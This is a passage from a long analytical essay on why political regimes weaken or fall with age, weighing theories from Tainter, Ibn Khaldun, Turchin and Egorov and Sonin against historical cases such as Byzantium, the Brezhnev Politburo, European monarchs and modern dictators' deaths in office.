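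The collapse also follows almost directly from the rule about appointments, since the society keeps adding administrators even when the last fifty have made things worse. Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that their bureaucracy can shrink only through random switching, and that they left out competition and resource depletion. In the referees' reports on the journal version (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2024), one referee observed that complexity falls when an administrator becomes a laborer again, which departs from Tainter's premise, and asked whether revolutions might act as resets. Another thought the parameters looked ad hoc.

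### When cutting the bureaucracy comes too late

*Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018), by Ugo Bardi and colleagues, tests the same theory without simulating individuals. Its model tracks stocks of resources, economic capital, bureaucracy and pollution. Energy passes from one stock to the next, with some lost along the way, as in a food chain. The size of the bureaucracy represents complexity.

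As the resource runs down, everything that depends on it eventually shrinks. The same size of bureaucracy therefore coincides with high production while the society is growing and low production while it is declining. Cutting the bureaucracy back to its earlier size does not restore the earlier conditions, because the resource is gone. Bardi and colleagues point to the depletion of mines as another cause of Rome's decline. If they are right, the mint may have been short of silver regardless of what the army cost.

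The two models have opposite implications for reform. In the network model, the resource does not degrade, so a ruler who could send most of the administrators back to the fields would restore output at once. In the model with stocks, the same reform would save on salaries, but the state would still be poor because its resources are depleted. Both models show that Tainter's argument can produce a collapse from explicit assumptions. Historical evidence is needed to decide which assumptions suit a given state, since that depends on whether it has used up its soil, mines or forests.

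### The difficulty of measuring returns

Tainter conceded that he could not test the theory statistically, because ancient states did not keep the necessary records. He instead asked whether it made sense of three societies that had collapsed. He did not compare them with equally complex societies that lasted, so the cases cannot show that declining returns make collapse more likely.

He also argued that most rival explanations fit inside his own. He reasoned that invasions, droughts and peasant revolts are common, so a society destroyed by one must already have been weak. That may often be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because after any collapse an observer can infer that returns must have been falling.

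Modern data are better, but they cover health care and research. Tainter divided American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health, and found that this productivity index fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. The index halves whenever the share doubles and life expectancy stays the same, even if the extra spending relieves a great deal of pain. According to Utah State University, Tainter and colleagues later examined three million patents and found that since the mid-1970s research teams had grown while patents per inventor had fallen. This is decent evidence that some problems get harder to solve, but it doesn't measure what a government gains by adding more officials.

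### How new energy moves the curve

A society that finds a new source of energy can support more complexity than before, as Rome did through conquest and industrial Europe did with coal. Tainter accepts this and draws a second version of his curve, in which benefits start to rise again when the new supply arrives. He expects that returns will later decline again, as they did after Rome's conquests.

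Early modern Europe is the hardest case for the theory, because its states kept adding complexity at ruinous expense but the system as a whole did not collapse. Tainter notes that several armies grew tenfold between 1500 and 1700 and Spain's debts rose by 3,000% in the century after 1556. Europe could not sustain this spending from its own resources and relied on colonies, and later on fossil fuels. Tainter attributes this partly to ingenuity and partly to luck.

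If so, we can use the theory to identify a vulnerable state only when we also know that no new supply is coming. Age alone is then a poor guide, because a 300-year-old state that has just opened its first coal mines may have larger reserves than it had at 50.

### Old states under new regimes

Complexity only partly meets the test of accumulation. It grows with the number of problems a state has tackled, so a long war may add far more of it than a quiet century. It also belongs more to the state than to the regime, so a new regime can be burdened from its first day, as it can be by Olson's guilds and banks after a coup. The men who seized the Roman throne in the third century, for example, also took over the legions, the tax rolls and the grain dole.

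Tainter's theory links complexity to failure more directly than Olson's does, because complexity uses up a state's reserves instead of slowing its growth. Siena built expensive modern fortifications against Florence in the sixteenth century, had no money left for its army, and lost its independence. But Tainter combines two different claims. The first is that once returns on complexity decline, collapse needs little more than enough time for an overwhelming calamity to arrive. That would be true of any regime whose risk of collapse stayed constant. The second is that an old society can succumb to a calamity it would once have survived. Only the second claim describes aging, although Tainter dismisses talk of the "senescence" of societies as subjective.

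He defines collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of complexity, and he insists that "Collapse is not the same thing as change of regime." In his account, a society can collapse only if no strong neighbor can take it over. If there is such a neighbor, declining returns lead to conquest or slow disintegration instead. A ruling group loses power in either case, so the theory may explain more regime failures than he set out to explain.

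### How Byzantium shed its costs

Tainter's own counterexample is the eastern Roman, or Byzantine, Empire. In 616, during a long war with Persia, the emperor Heraclius cut military pay by half. The empire won that war and then lost Syria, Palestine and Egypt, its richest provinces, to Arab armies. Within about ten years it held roughly a third of its former land, and its tax income may have fallen by as much as 75%.

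Third-century emperors had met a comparable crisis by adding soldiers, officials and taxes. The Byzantines had too few taxpayers left for that. Around 659 the government halved pay again, to a quarter of the original rate. When it could not afford even that, it gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service. The troops now fed themselves, so the government needed fewer tax officials. It also merged provincial civil administration into the army. Tainter argues that the soldiers also fought better, because they were defending their own farms. The empire recovered Greece in the eighth century, nearly doubled in size after 840, and reached the Danube again in the early eleventh century.

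The simplification may be only part of the reason the empire survived and later expanded. Most of the expansion came about two centuries after the pay cuts. Constantinople had triple walls, and mountains protected the empire's remaining territory in Anatolia. Open Letters Monthly's review of the historian John Haldon's *The Empire That Would Not Die* stresses that the state had a good chance of surviving as long as the provincial elites who led its armies and collected its taxes stayed loyal. Tainter himself had argued in 1988 that the East did not collapse as the West had because any territory it lost went to a strong rival.

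Still, the case shows that a regime can reduce its complexity without bringing itself down. Heraclius made the first pay cut and his grandson Constans II was emperor at the time of the second, so a single dynasty carried the reform through. But the Byzantines were cutting the pay of an army they could not afford, so the case does not show that a regime can simplify before it has to. Tainter calls such systematic simplification "truly rare" and thinks that institutions turn to it only when they can no longer carry on as before. A regime in less trouble would have to dismiss officials and soldiers whom it could still pay and still needed to keep order.

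## The view that ruling elites become closed, overcrowded and badly informed

A regime can also weaken through changes in the people who run it, even if its offices cost no more than before. The rulers may lose the solidarity that won them power. Too many people may compete for too few high posts, or the leader may fill those posts with loyal people who know little. These are separate processes, though writers often treat them as one and call it elite decay, and fixing one can make another worse.

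### Ibn Khaldun's four generations

The North African scholar Ibn Khaldun argued in *The Muqaddimah* (1377) that a group wins power through *asabiyya*, the willingness of its members to defend one another and press their claims together. The English translation calls this "group feeling". Ibn Khaldun thought it was strongest among desert tribes, who had few possessions and shared them.

Holding power then wears group feeling away. The first generation of a dynasty is tough, and its members share the glory of the conquest. The second settles into luxury and lets one man claim all the glory, although its members knew the founders and keep many of their habits. By the third generation, people have forgotten desert life and expect the dynasty to protect them. The fourth destroys the family's remaining prestige. Its leader imagines people obey him because of his birth, treats his kinsmen with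 contempt, and loses their support to another branch of the family.

The ruler causes some of this deliberately. His relatives have as good a claim to the throne as he does, so he shuts them out and promotes clients who depend on him. This protects him from them but leaves fewer people who would fight for the dynasty as their own.

Ibn Khaldun allows 40 years for a generation and concludes that few dynasties last much beyond 120 years. The 40-year figure deserves little weight, because he supports it with physicians' and astrologers' views on the human life span and with the Israelites' forty years in the desert. He also drew on a limited set of cases, since the *Muqaddima* introduces a chronicle of mainly North African Muslim dynasties (Leezenberg 2024, *Ibn Khaldûn, The Muqaddima, 1377*). One exception, the Ottoman dynasty, lasted more than six centuries.

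Ibn Khaldun's mechanism holds up better than his number. He says that a senile dynasty can survive if nobody attacks it but can no longer repel anyone who does, which is aging in the strict sense. He also thought that luxury strengthens a dynasty at first, because its people have more children and attract more followers, so the hazard could fall for a generation or two before it rose. As with Tainter's declining returns, group feeling is hard to measure separately from the collapse it is supposed to explain.

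A ruler could reverse this kind of aging by recruiting hardier soldiers from outside. The sultans of Egypt kept buying new military slaves, called Mamluks, because the sons of earlier ones had grown up in comfort. In what is now Tunisia, rulers hired Arabs and Zanata Berbers, and the dynasty gained what *The Muqaddimah* calls a "new life, unaffected by senility". But outsiders then hold the weapons. The Mamluks had been the slave soldiers of Egypt's previous dynasty, and they overthrew it in 1250. Their sultanate continued to import recruits and lasted until 1517, more than twice as long as Ibn Khaldun's limit.

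### Too many candidates for too few posts

Peter Turchin used the idea of *asabiyya* in his early work, but his best-known theory, which he calls structural-demographic theory, is about the size of the elite. He developed it from the sociologist Jack Goldstone's research on revolutions in early modern Europe and Asia.

The overcrowding starts with population growth. When there are more workers than jobs, wages lag behind the rest of the economy. Employers and landowners keep the difference, so more families become rich enough to seek high office for their children. The number of offices grows more slowly, and the result is elite overproduction. If 120 candidates compete for 100 posts, 20 are disappointed. If the pool grows by two-thirds to 200 candidates, the number disappointed rises fivefold to 100. The disappointed candidates have money, education and a grievance, and they can lead the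 poorer people whose wages have fallen behind. Meanwhile the state falls into debt and may be unable to buy off either group.

Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, combine these pressures in a Political Stress Indicator, Ψ:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP, the mass mobilization potential, measures how ready ordinary people are to protest. EMP, the elite mobilization potential, measures competition within the elite, and SFD is state fiscal distress. Each is itself a product:

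- MMP = (1/w) × (share of people living in cities) × (share of people aged 20 to 29), where w is the typical wage divided by GDP per person.
- EMP = (1/ε) × (e/s), where ε is average elite income divided by GDP per person, e is the elite's share of the population, and s is the number of government jobs per person.
- SFD = (national debt/GDP) × (1 − T), where T is the share of people who trust the government.

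Because the index multiplies its three main components, it rises fast when they all grow together. If each starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year, each doubles in 35 years, and the index reaches 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. After 70 years each component is at 4 and the index is at 64. If only one component grew, the index would be at 2 after 35 years and 4 after 70.

Multiplying the three numbers makes some sense, because angry workers and ambitious leaders are each less dangerous without the other. But the curve is steep partly because of this choice of formula. An average of the same numbers would have only doubled every 35 years. The index is also not a hazard rate, and nobody has shown that a regime scoring 8 is eight times as likely to fall as one scoring 1.

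The elite component is particularly sensitive to numbers. In the model, elites divide whatever workers do not receive, which gives ε = (1 − λw)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labor force. Substituting this into the formula for EMP gives

EMP = e² / [s × (1 − λw)]

If wages and government jobs stay the same, an elite that grows by 10% therefore raises EMP by 21%. The model also calculates e from wages, assuming that people move up into the elite whenever w is below a set level. Low wages therefore make the elite richer at first, but later overcrowd it as more people join.

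### How the forecast fared

In February 2010 Turchin predicted, in a one-page letter to the journal *Nature*, that the next decade would bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe, although riots and demonstrations had been declining for decades. Turchin and Korotayev checked the prediction against an international archive of protests and concluded that it had been accurate. They found that both demonstrations and riots in the United States became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010. Britain followed the same pattern, and unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain.

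Turchin was assessing his own forecast. Protest did rise, but his theory may not explain it. Unrest rose at about the same time in five countries with different wages, debts and elites, which could equally suggest a common cause such as the 2008 financial crisis. All five regimes survived the decade, and the protests were milder than those of the 1960s. In the United States, peaceful demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one after 2010, whereas riots had dominated the earlier peak.

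*The structural-demographic theory revisited* (Georgescu, 2023) tested the reasoning behind the forecast on American data and found that each step failed. Automation accounted for 63% of the variation in wages across groups of workers between 1980 and 2016, and labor supply for only about 11%. In Turchin's model, elite incomes peak around 1987 and then fall, but the share of national income going to the richest fifth of households kept rising. Law students, a common stand-in for people seeking elite careers, did not grow as a share of the population before 2009, and then declined. When Georgescu replaced the model's elite figures with the household data, the political stress index stayed flat.

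That last result is damaging, because the steep rise in the index depended on elite numbers and incomes that Turchin and Korotayev calculated from wages instead of measuring. Georgescu's substitutes are imperfect too. The richest fifth of households is always a fifth, so its share of income cannot show whether a growing elite has less income per member. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* calls the whole thesis "conceptually confused and empirically false", whereas Georgescu accepts that evidence supports the theory for preindustrial societies.

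The historical record is more favorable, though scholars have mostly chosen cases where a crisis occurred. Goldstone found that the index rose before the English Civil War and also fitted the French Revolution. *Squeezed from the top* (2024) applies the theory to Chile and reports that over 80 years, major periods of conflict followed periods when some social groups had outgrown the resources available to them.

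After more than twenty years, the theory has many applications but hardly any independent tests. The latest assessment, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, November 2026), reviewed 127 works in Turchin's field, 44 of which he wrote or co-wrote. Of the 127, 35 dealt mainly with this theory, and 16 of those applied it to cases. Only two of the 35, Georgescu's study and Turchin and Korotayev's review of their own forecast, set out to test the theory, and they disagree.

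Even if the theory is right, it ties these pressures only loosely to a regime's age. Turchin and Korotayev expect the pressures to rise and fall in waves of two to three centuries, driven by population and wages. The United States has had the same constitution through two such waves, one before the Civil War and one now. A regime founded in the middle of a wave would be under heavy pressure while still young. But regimes often begin just after a war or revolution has thinned the elite, so pressure may well rise with age over their first century or so.

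### Why a frightened ruler prefers a worse adviser

Dictators with ministries, spies and expert councils still make disastrous decisions. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, explain this with a game-theoretic model of "degenerate autocracy", in which repression and bad advice reinforce each other.

In each round, a leader may face a challenger. She is vulnerable with probability q, but does not know whether she is. She can take a precaution, which always saves her but requires some sacrifice, or do nothing, which is fatal if she is vulnerable. So she appoints an adviser to find out. His competence, θ, is the probability that he judges this correctly, and it ranges from ½ (guesswork) to 1 (certainty).

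The adviser may see danger and report that all is well. If the challenger then wins, he collects a reward R. If the leader survives, she learns that he lied and imposes a punishment π. An honest adviser gets a wage w. He stays loyal as long as

R ≤ w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π)

For an adviser who is never wrong, the second term is zero, so he will betray the leader for anything above his wage. The risk of having misread the situation keeps a less competent adviser honest, because if the leader is safe after all, his lie will bring him only punishment.

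The table illustrates this with invented numbers: a 30% chance of vulnerability, a wage of 1, a punishment of 4, and exponentially distributed rewards with a mean of 2.

| Adviser is right | Lies when he sees danger | Leader loses power | Leader takes precautions | Needless precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 32% | 11.6% | 23% | 5% |
| 80% of the time | 14% | 9.4% | 33% | 12% |

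In this example, the better adviser saves the leader money but leaves her less safe, so she switches to the worse one once losing power would cost her more than about 4.3 times as much as a precaution.

Repression makes losing power more dangerous for a leader. The winner of each struggle can execute the loser or spare her. A spared rival usually returns in the next round. Executing her may delay the next challenge, but it gives the leader a lasting reputation for killing opponents. Egorov and Sonin show that the leader will then execute every later opponent too, since her reputation cannot get any worse. Unless she is likely to die soon anyway, anyone who defeats her will execute her, because letting her return would be too dangerous. With her life at stake, she appoints more loyal and less competent advisers, makes worse decisions, and goes on repressing.

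The model always has an equilibrium in which every winner executes the loser, because a leader who expects to die if she falls gains nothing by showing mercy. It can also have a peaceful equilibrium, in which losers survive and leaders employ advisers at least as competent as those in the violent one. On mixed paths, a peaceful period ends in a run of executions, which may stop when a leader with a violent past dies of natural causes.

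The model explains bad decisions better than it explains the fall of regimes. In the table, moving to the more loyal adviser raises the share of wrong decisions from 16% to 21%, counting both needless precautions and fatal mistakes, but it lowers the leader's chance of losing power. The direction does not depend on the numbers, because the more a leader has to lose, the more she will give up to reduce the risk of overthrow in the next struggle. Egorov and Sonin nevertheless describe the outcome as a growing chance of a fatal mistake. That conclusion follows only if the same weak advisers also handle other questions, such as whether to start a war. Egorov and Sonin suggest this themselves, and it is plausible, but their equations don't include it.

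Egorov and Sonin's examples are mostly of this wider kind. Vladimir Putin gave high posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and before invading Ukraine in 2022 he ignored military and diplomatic experts unless they fully supported the war. Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost, and soon fell. These are known disasters, so they cannot show how often frightened dictators avoid one. They also cite broader evidence that authoritarian leaders pursue worse policies toward the end of their tenure. Spain's Francisco Franco was an exception. He brought in capable economic reformers in the late 1950s, but only after repression had fallen sharply.

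In this model, the danger depends more on the leader than on the regime. It rises sharply when she first has someone executed and then stays level. If every new leader does the same, the regime gets bad advice throughout its life, which makes it fragile at any age. A council can reduce the problem, because a member who lies cannot be sure that the others will lie too. The problem would disappear if no rival could reward the adviser, which is one reason a dictator might want an AI adviser.

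### The Politburo that grew old together

The Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev is the standard example of a closed elite. In April 1966 the 11 full members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, had an average age of about 58. By March 1981 it had 14 full members, with an average age of 69. The party congress that month reelected all 14. The oldest, Arvid Pelshe, was 82, and Mikhail Gorbachev, at 50, was the only one under 55.

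The Central Committee, the larger body below the Politburo, had closed as well. Only about half of its full members kept their seats at the 1961 congress, under Nikita Khrushchev, compared with roughly four-fifths at each congress under Brezhnev. Officials lower down had to wait for someone to die, and eventually three leaders died within two and a half years: Brezhnev in November 1982 at 75, his successor Yuri Andropov in February 1984 at 69, and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985 at 73.

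An earlier purge had helped create this elite. Khrushchev told the party in 1956 that Stalin's police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidates whom the 1934 congress elected to the Central Committee, most of them in 1937 and 1938. The purges emptied thousands of other posts, and young people filled them. Alexei Kosygin, later Brezhnev's prime minister, was running the textile industry at 34, and Dmitry Ustinov, later defense minister, took over armaments at 32. Much of this generation then rose, ruled and aged together, so a regime that replaces its elite all at once should expect the same problem some forty years later.

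Egorov and Sonin's model fits the Brezhnev years poorly. Soviet leaders had stopped executing defeated rivals after 1953, and Khrushchev lived on a pension after his colleagues removed him in 1964. According to the model, leaders who risked less by losing power should have had better advisers. Yet in December 1979 a few elderly leaders decided to invade Afghanistan over the objections of the chief of the general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov. The leaders' safety from one another may have been part of the problem, because it gave them little reason to make anyone retire.

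The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, after its leadership had been renewed. Gorbachev took over at 54 and within a year had removed three of the Politburo members of 1981. About 40% of the full members elected to the Central Committee at the 1986 congress were new. The old leadership had probably let problems accumulate, but Harrison traces much of the final budget crisis to decisions made after 1985. The case is therefore good evidence that an elite can close with age, but much weaker evidence that a closed elite brings a regime down.

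### What it costs to replace an elite

Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, credit Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, from 1930 to 1994, and the Chinese Communist Party, from 1976 to 2019, with regularly rotating their top leaders. Rotation also eases overcrowding. Cutting the average time served on a 24-seat committee from 20 years to 10 would raise the number of openings per decade from about 12 to about 24. Turchin's index would not reflect this change, because it counts government jobs but not how often they fall vacant.

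China may soon bring in a younger group of leaders. ZN.ua's *Із дипломами Гарварду, але вірні партії* (2026), which relays an article in *The Economist*, reports that the "seventh generation" could take more than 40% of Politburo seats at the 2027 congress. These politicians were born in the late 1960s and the 1970s and grew up as China was opening to the world. Xi Jinping, who is 73, will most likely keep the top post. ZN.ua leaves open whether the newcomers would govern differently. Lowering the average age would address the problem that Brezhnev's Politburo had, but it would do little to improve the quality of advice if Xi chose the new members for loyalty.

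Forced retirement makes enemies of people who still hold power. In 1961 Khrushchev had the party adopt a rule that at least a quarter of the Central Committee must change at every congress. His colleagues ousted him three years later, and the next congress dropped the rule. Forced retirement also loses experience. Officials accept it more readily if they trust their successors to leave them alone.

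Purges can clear out an elite much faster, but they kill or exile capable people and give everyone else more reason to fear losing power. In Egorov and Sonin's model, that fear drives leaders toward loyal but incompetent advisers. A purge can therefore open up a closed elite while making it worse informed.

Overcrowding is harder to undo by decree. A government can create more posts, but it has to pay for them, which is the burden Tainter described. It can also raise wages, so that less of the economy's surplus goes into making new elites. Hoyer et al. (2025) examined societies that had reached the early stages of violent crisis but managed to "turn the tide" through major reforms. In *End Times* (2023), Turchin gives the example of Britain in the decades after 1819, when the country widened the vote and millions emigrated. The British elite kept power but had to share it with people it had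 previously shut out.

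## The view that regimes are most at risk when power changes hands

A government can put off replacing its ministers, but it has to replace a ruler who dies. Many writers have thought that regimes are most likely to fall when this happens. The record of kings and dictators partly supports that view, but it gives much less reason to think that handovers become more dangerous as a regime ages.

### The ruler's dilemma

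The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Autocracy* (1987) that a ruler is in danger with or without an heir. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Kokkonen and Sundell separated his argument into two problems and tested it on European monarchs.

Without an heir, the ruler's supporters have a coordination problem. Generals and ministers back him because he rewards them with land, offices or money, and most would rather keep what they have than risk trying to seize power. But the rewards may stop when he dies, so an old ruler's promises are worth less every year. His supporters expect a fight for the throne in which the losers may be imprisoned or executed, so the safest course may be to try to seize power before anyone else does, while he is still alive.

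Naming an heir lets everyone rally around one person, but it creates what the political scientist John Herz called the crown-prince problem. The heir takes over as soon as the ruler dies and gathers power while he waits, so he has the motive and the means for a coup. Elizabeth I of England put off naming a successor for this reason. According to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), she told the Scottish ambassador that her people always had "their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed."

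Tullock's solution was to make the eldest son heir, since he is usually young enough to wait. Suppose the ruler will probably live another 12 years, an heir who waits has a 90% chance of inheriting, and a coup succeeds half the time but leaves the plotter with nothing if it fails. A son with 40 years ahead of him can expect 0.9 × 28 ≈ 25 years on the throne if he waits and 0.5 × 40 = 20 if he strikes, so he waits. A brother with 15 years ahead of him can expect only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 years if he waits and 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 if he strikes.

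Under primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, the king doesn't have to choose an heir. The elite knows years in advance whom to support, and the king cannot easily upset its plans by changing his mind.

### What happened to 961 European monarchs

Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. They compared primogeniture with election, in which a small elite chose the king, usually from a single family, and with agnatic seniority, in which the ruler's eldest brother inherited.

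| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |
| Depositions per 100 years of rule | 0.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

The last row follows from the share deposed and the average reign.

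Depositions might have become rarer everywhere while primogeniture was spreading, so Kokkonen and Sundell also estimated hazard rates that allowed for changes over time. A monarch under primogeniture had a 75% lower hazard of deposition than an elected one. The difference shrank to 63% after they controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. Twelve states changed their succession rule during the period. When Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state only with itself, the hazard was still 66% to 79% lower under primogeniture than under election, depending on the list of depositions used.

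Rulers were most at risk when their heirs were their brothers. In the same comparisons within states, the hazard under agnatic seniority, in which brothers inherit before sons, was at least 2.6 times the hazard under election. Elective monarchies often had no clear heir, so Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler is safer with no heir than with one about his own age.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. Monarchs succeeded by a brother were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne by force as those succeeded by a son. But conspirators who murder a king have good reason not to crown his son, so the coup may explain the choice of successor rather than the reverse.

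Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a succession law as in force only if at least one handover had followed it and the new monarch had survived the first year. A state whose first attempt at primogeniture ended in a coup would therefore have stayed in its old category, which probably makes primogeniture look safer than it was. A king may also have needed a firm grip on power before he could impose the rule. The effect is probably real, since it is large and appears both within and between states, but the 75% estimate may be too high.

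### Natural deaths and civil wars

A king's murder may be an early sign of a civil war that was coming anyway, so a war that follows it does not show that the handover caused the war. Kokkonen and Sundell's later study, which the political scientist Ken Opalo summarizes in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, avoids this problem by using natural deaths, whose timing does not depend on political crises. If civil wars break out more often after such deaths, the handover itself is the likely cause.

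The study covers 28 states over 800 years. It found that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war, and that wars of succession declined drastically when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

One weakness of primogeniture is that the eldest son may be a child. When King John of England died in 1216, his heir, Henry III, was nine years old. The regent had to fight a civil war, drive off a French prince who wanted the throne, and repeatedly confirm Magna Carta. Henry still kept his crown for 56 years.

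China was stable without primogeniture. Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* reports that only about 45% of the emperors who relied on hereditary rule left the throne to their firstborn sons, but Chinese rulers were about as secure as European ones. An emperor could have children by many women, so he rarely lacked a son and could often choose the ablest. The political scientist Yuhua Wang found that having a son was associated with a 50% lower hazard of deposition. Part of that association may exist because rulers who were deposed young had less time to father a son.

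In a review of *The Politics of Succession*, which Kokkonen and Sundell wrote with Jørgen Møller, the historian Jonathan Lyon (2023) remarks that the book is "much cagier" about China than about Europe or the Islamic world. The Chinese case suggests that the book gives too much credit to one European succession rule. A ruler may need only a much younger heir whom the elite accepts.

A predictable heir can also be a poor general. In *Storm from the Steppes*, Smith (2025) compared more than 300 Eurasian dynasties between 1000 and 1799. Rulers reigned for just over 15 years on average where sons succeeded fathers, and for about six years elsewhere. But father-to-son succession endured only in areas that the cavalry armies of Inner Asia could not easily conquer. Closer to the steppe, dynasties needed adults who could win battles, and tolerated violent contests for the throne to get them. Father-to-son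 succession may therefore protect a ruler from his own court but leave the realm more exposed to its neighbors.

### When dictators die in office

Dictators' deaths seem to cause much less trouble than the history of monarchies would suggest. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, examined all 79 autocratic leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They give the main results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*:

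| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

Uzbekistan is a typical case. Islam Karimov, who had ruled since independence in 1991, died in September 2016. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but the prime minister did instead, and the political system carried on as before.

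The contrast between 87% and 43% makes these deaths look safer than they were, because the other exits include coups and revolts, whose organizers often intend to bring down the regime. A more useful comparison is between the year after a death and an ordinary year. If 87% of regimes are intact after one year and 76% after five, about 3.3% of the survivors fail in each of the four years between. The 13% failure rate around the time of the death is about four times as high. "The following year" may extend to nearly two years after the death, which would reduce the ratio to about two, but the handover was still the riskier time.

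The two groups of studies also measure different outcomes. Kokkonen and Sundell record a deposition even if the king's killer preserves the monarchy, whereas Kendall-Taylor and Frantz ask whether the regime survived.

A dictator who dies of natural causes in office has also already escaped the danger that Tullock described. The 79 who died this way had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for leaders who left in other ways. If an heir strikes early, or the generals stage a coup because the ruler looks ill, he is counted among the leaders who left in other ways. Dictators who last until death tend to leave behind people who chose to support them and who could lose their privileges in a fight.

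This does not explain why natural deaths set off civil wars in medieval Europe, since those kings had also survived until then. But the medieval comparison was with times when no king had died, and medieval elites had no ruling party through which to agree on a successor.

We cannot learn much more from modern monarchies because there are too few cases. Political Violence at Glance's *The king is dead long live the king* (2015) counts 154 leaders who died in office around the world between 1875 and 2004, only 12 of them in countries with hereditary succession. In those 12 cases, no civil war broke out in the country in the year of the death or the year after. Even if each death had carried a 5% risk of civil war, there would have been a 54% chance of seeing none.

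### Tanzania and Guinea

When dictators died in office, 22% of highly personalized regimes collapsed, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or another established institution. But the label "party" can mislead. Meng notes in *Constraining Dictatorship* that autocrats had a ruling party 87% of the time between 1946 and 2008, yet 44% of their handovers were not peaceful.

Meng compares Tanzania with Guinea. After independence, both had a single ruling party, a legislature and regular elections. In Guinea, President Ahmed Sékou Touré made himself look irreplaceable. The constitution set out no clear succession procedure, and he left the post of defense minister vacant for long periods. His appointees to the post lasted less than three years on average. He died after emergency heart surgery in 1984, and the army seized power before anyone had settled the succession. It promptly dissolved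 the party and the assembly and abolished the constitution.

Tanzania adopted term limits under its first president, Julius Nyerere, and made the vice president next in line. Presidents seldom changed their vice presidents, so everyone knew who would take over. Nyerere retired in 1985, and his party still governs. When President John Magufuli died in office in March 2021, the vice president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, succeeded him, as the constitution required.

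Meng argues that such rules work only if they give someone else real power. A vice president who has spent years in office has followers who can resist a president who tries to break the rules. The president accepts a more dangerous deputy in return for a regime that can outlive him.

That arrangement does not necessarily make him less safe. *Countering Coups*, a study of succession rules in dictatorships, finds that such rules protect leaders from coup attempts because ambitious insiders have more to gain by waiting than by plotting. Tullock's argument about the patient son uses the same reasoning, which here applies to people outside the family.

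However, two countries are too few to prove this. Nyerere may have been able to share power because his party was already loyal, in which case that loyalty explains both the rules and the regime's survival.

### Whether succession ended totalitarian zeal

In a 2005 Econlib post introducing a chapter he was writing on whether totalitarian rule could become permanent, the economist Bryan Caplan was more concerned with how handovers change a regime's behavior. The successors of Stalin and Mao did not share their zeal. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving toward a market economy.

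A totalitarian regime might avoid this by raising its future leaders in isolation from foreign ideas. But if it has freer rivals, Caplan argued, it must let its future leaders learn from abroad or it will fall dangerously far behind. He concluded that the great dangers were any technology that helped solve the succession problem and any movement toward world government, which would remove the rivals.

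North Korea fits his argument fairly well. The Kim family handed power from father to son in 1994 and again in 2011 without giving up much control, and the country has stayed isolated and poor.

But Caplan's cases are better evidence that succession changes what a regime does than that it makes a regime fall. The Soviet and Chinese regimes both became milder under new leaders, but the Soviet regime outlived Stalin by 38 years and the Chinese Communist Party is still in power. Less zealous successors may even have made both regimes more secure, by giving officials less reason to fear for their lives.

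Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, estimated that a cure for biological aging would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule, because most dictators lose power in other ways. If one dictator in six dies in office of natural causes, the whole gain would go to that sixth, and each of them would rule for another 24 years on average. Stalin and Mao both died this way.

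A ruler who did not age would also undo Tullock's solution. A son waits because he expects to outlive his father. If he no longer expects that, waiting gains him nothing, and even a risky coup starts to look better.

### China without an heir

The Chinese Communist Party has handed over power peacefully four times since 1949, by Meng's count. Xi Jinping has abandoned the rotation of top leaders that Deng established in the 1980s, and he has no evident successor.

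On November 24, 2026, the state news agency announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary. Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) gives the grounds only as suspected severe violations of discipline and laws. ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Chen as the fourth sitting Politburo member to fall in the current round of purges. Shanghai party secretaries have often risen to higher office, including Premier Li Qiang and Xi himself, who held the post in 2007. The Straits Times' *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026) reports that some observers had seen Chen as a possible candidate in 2027 for the Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party.

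Chen's fall looks like an example of the crown-prince problem. IANS's *Chinese President Xi Jinping's grip on power puts potential successors at risk* (2026) relays an article in *The Diplomat* suggesting that Chen's growing reputation, including praise from foreigners, may have unsettled Xi. That is plausible, but Bishop writes in *Another Politburo member goes down* (2026) that "we have no idea" what got Chen into trouble. Two of the other three fallen Politburo members, He Weidong and Zhang Youxia, were generals on the commission that runs the armed forces, so fear of heirs is unlikely to explain the whole purge.

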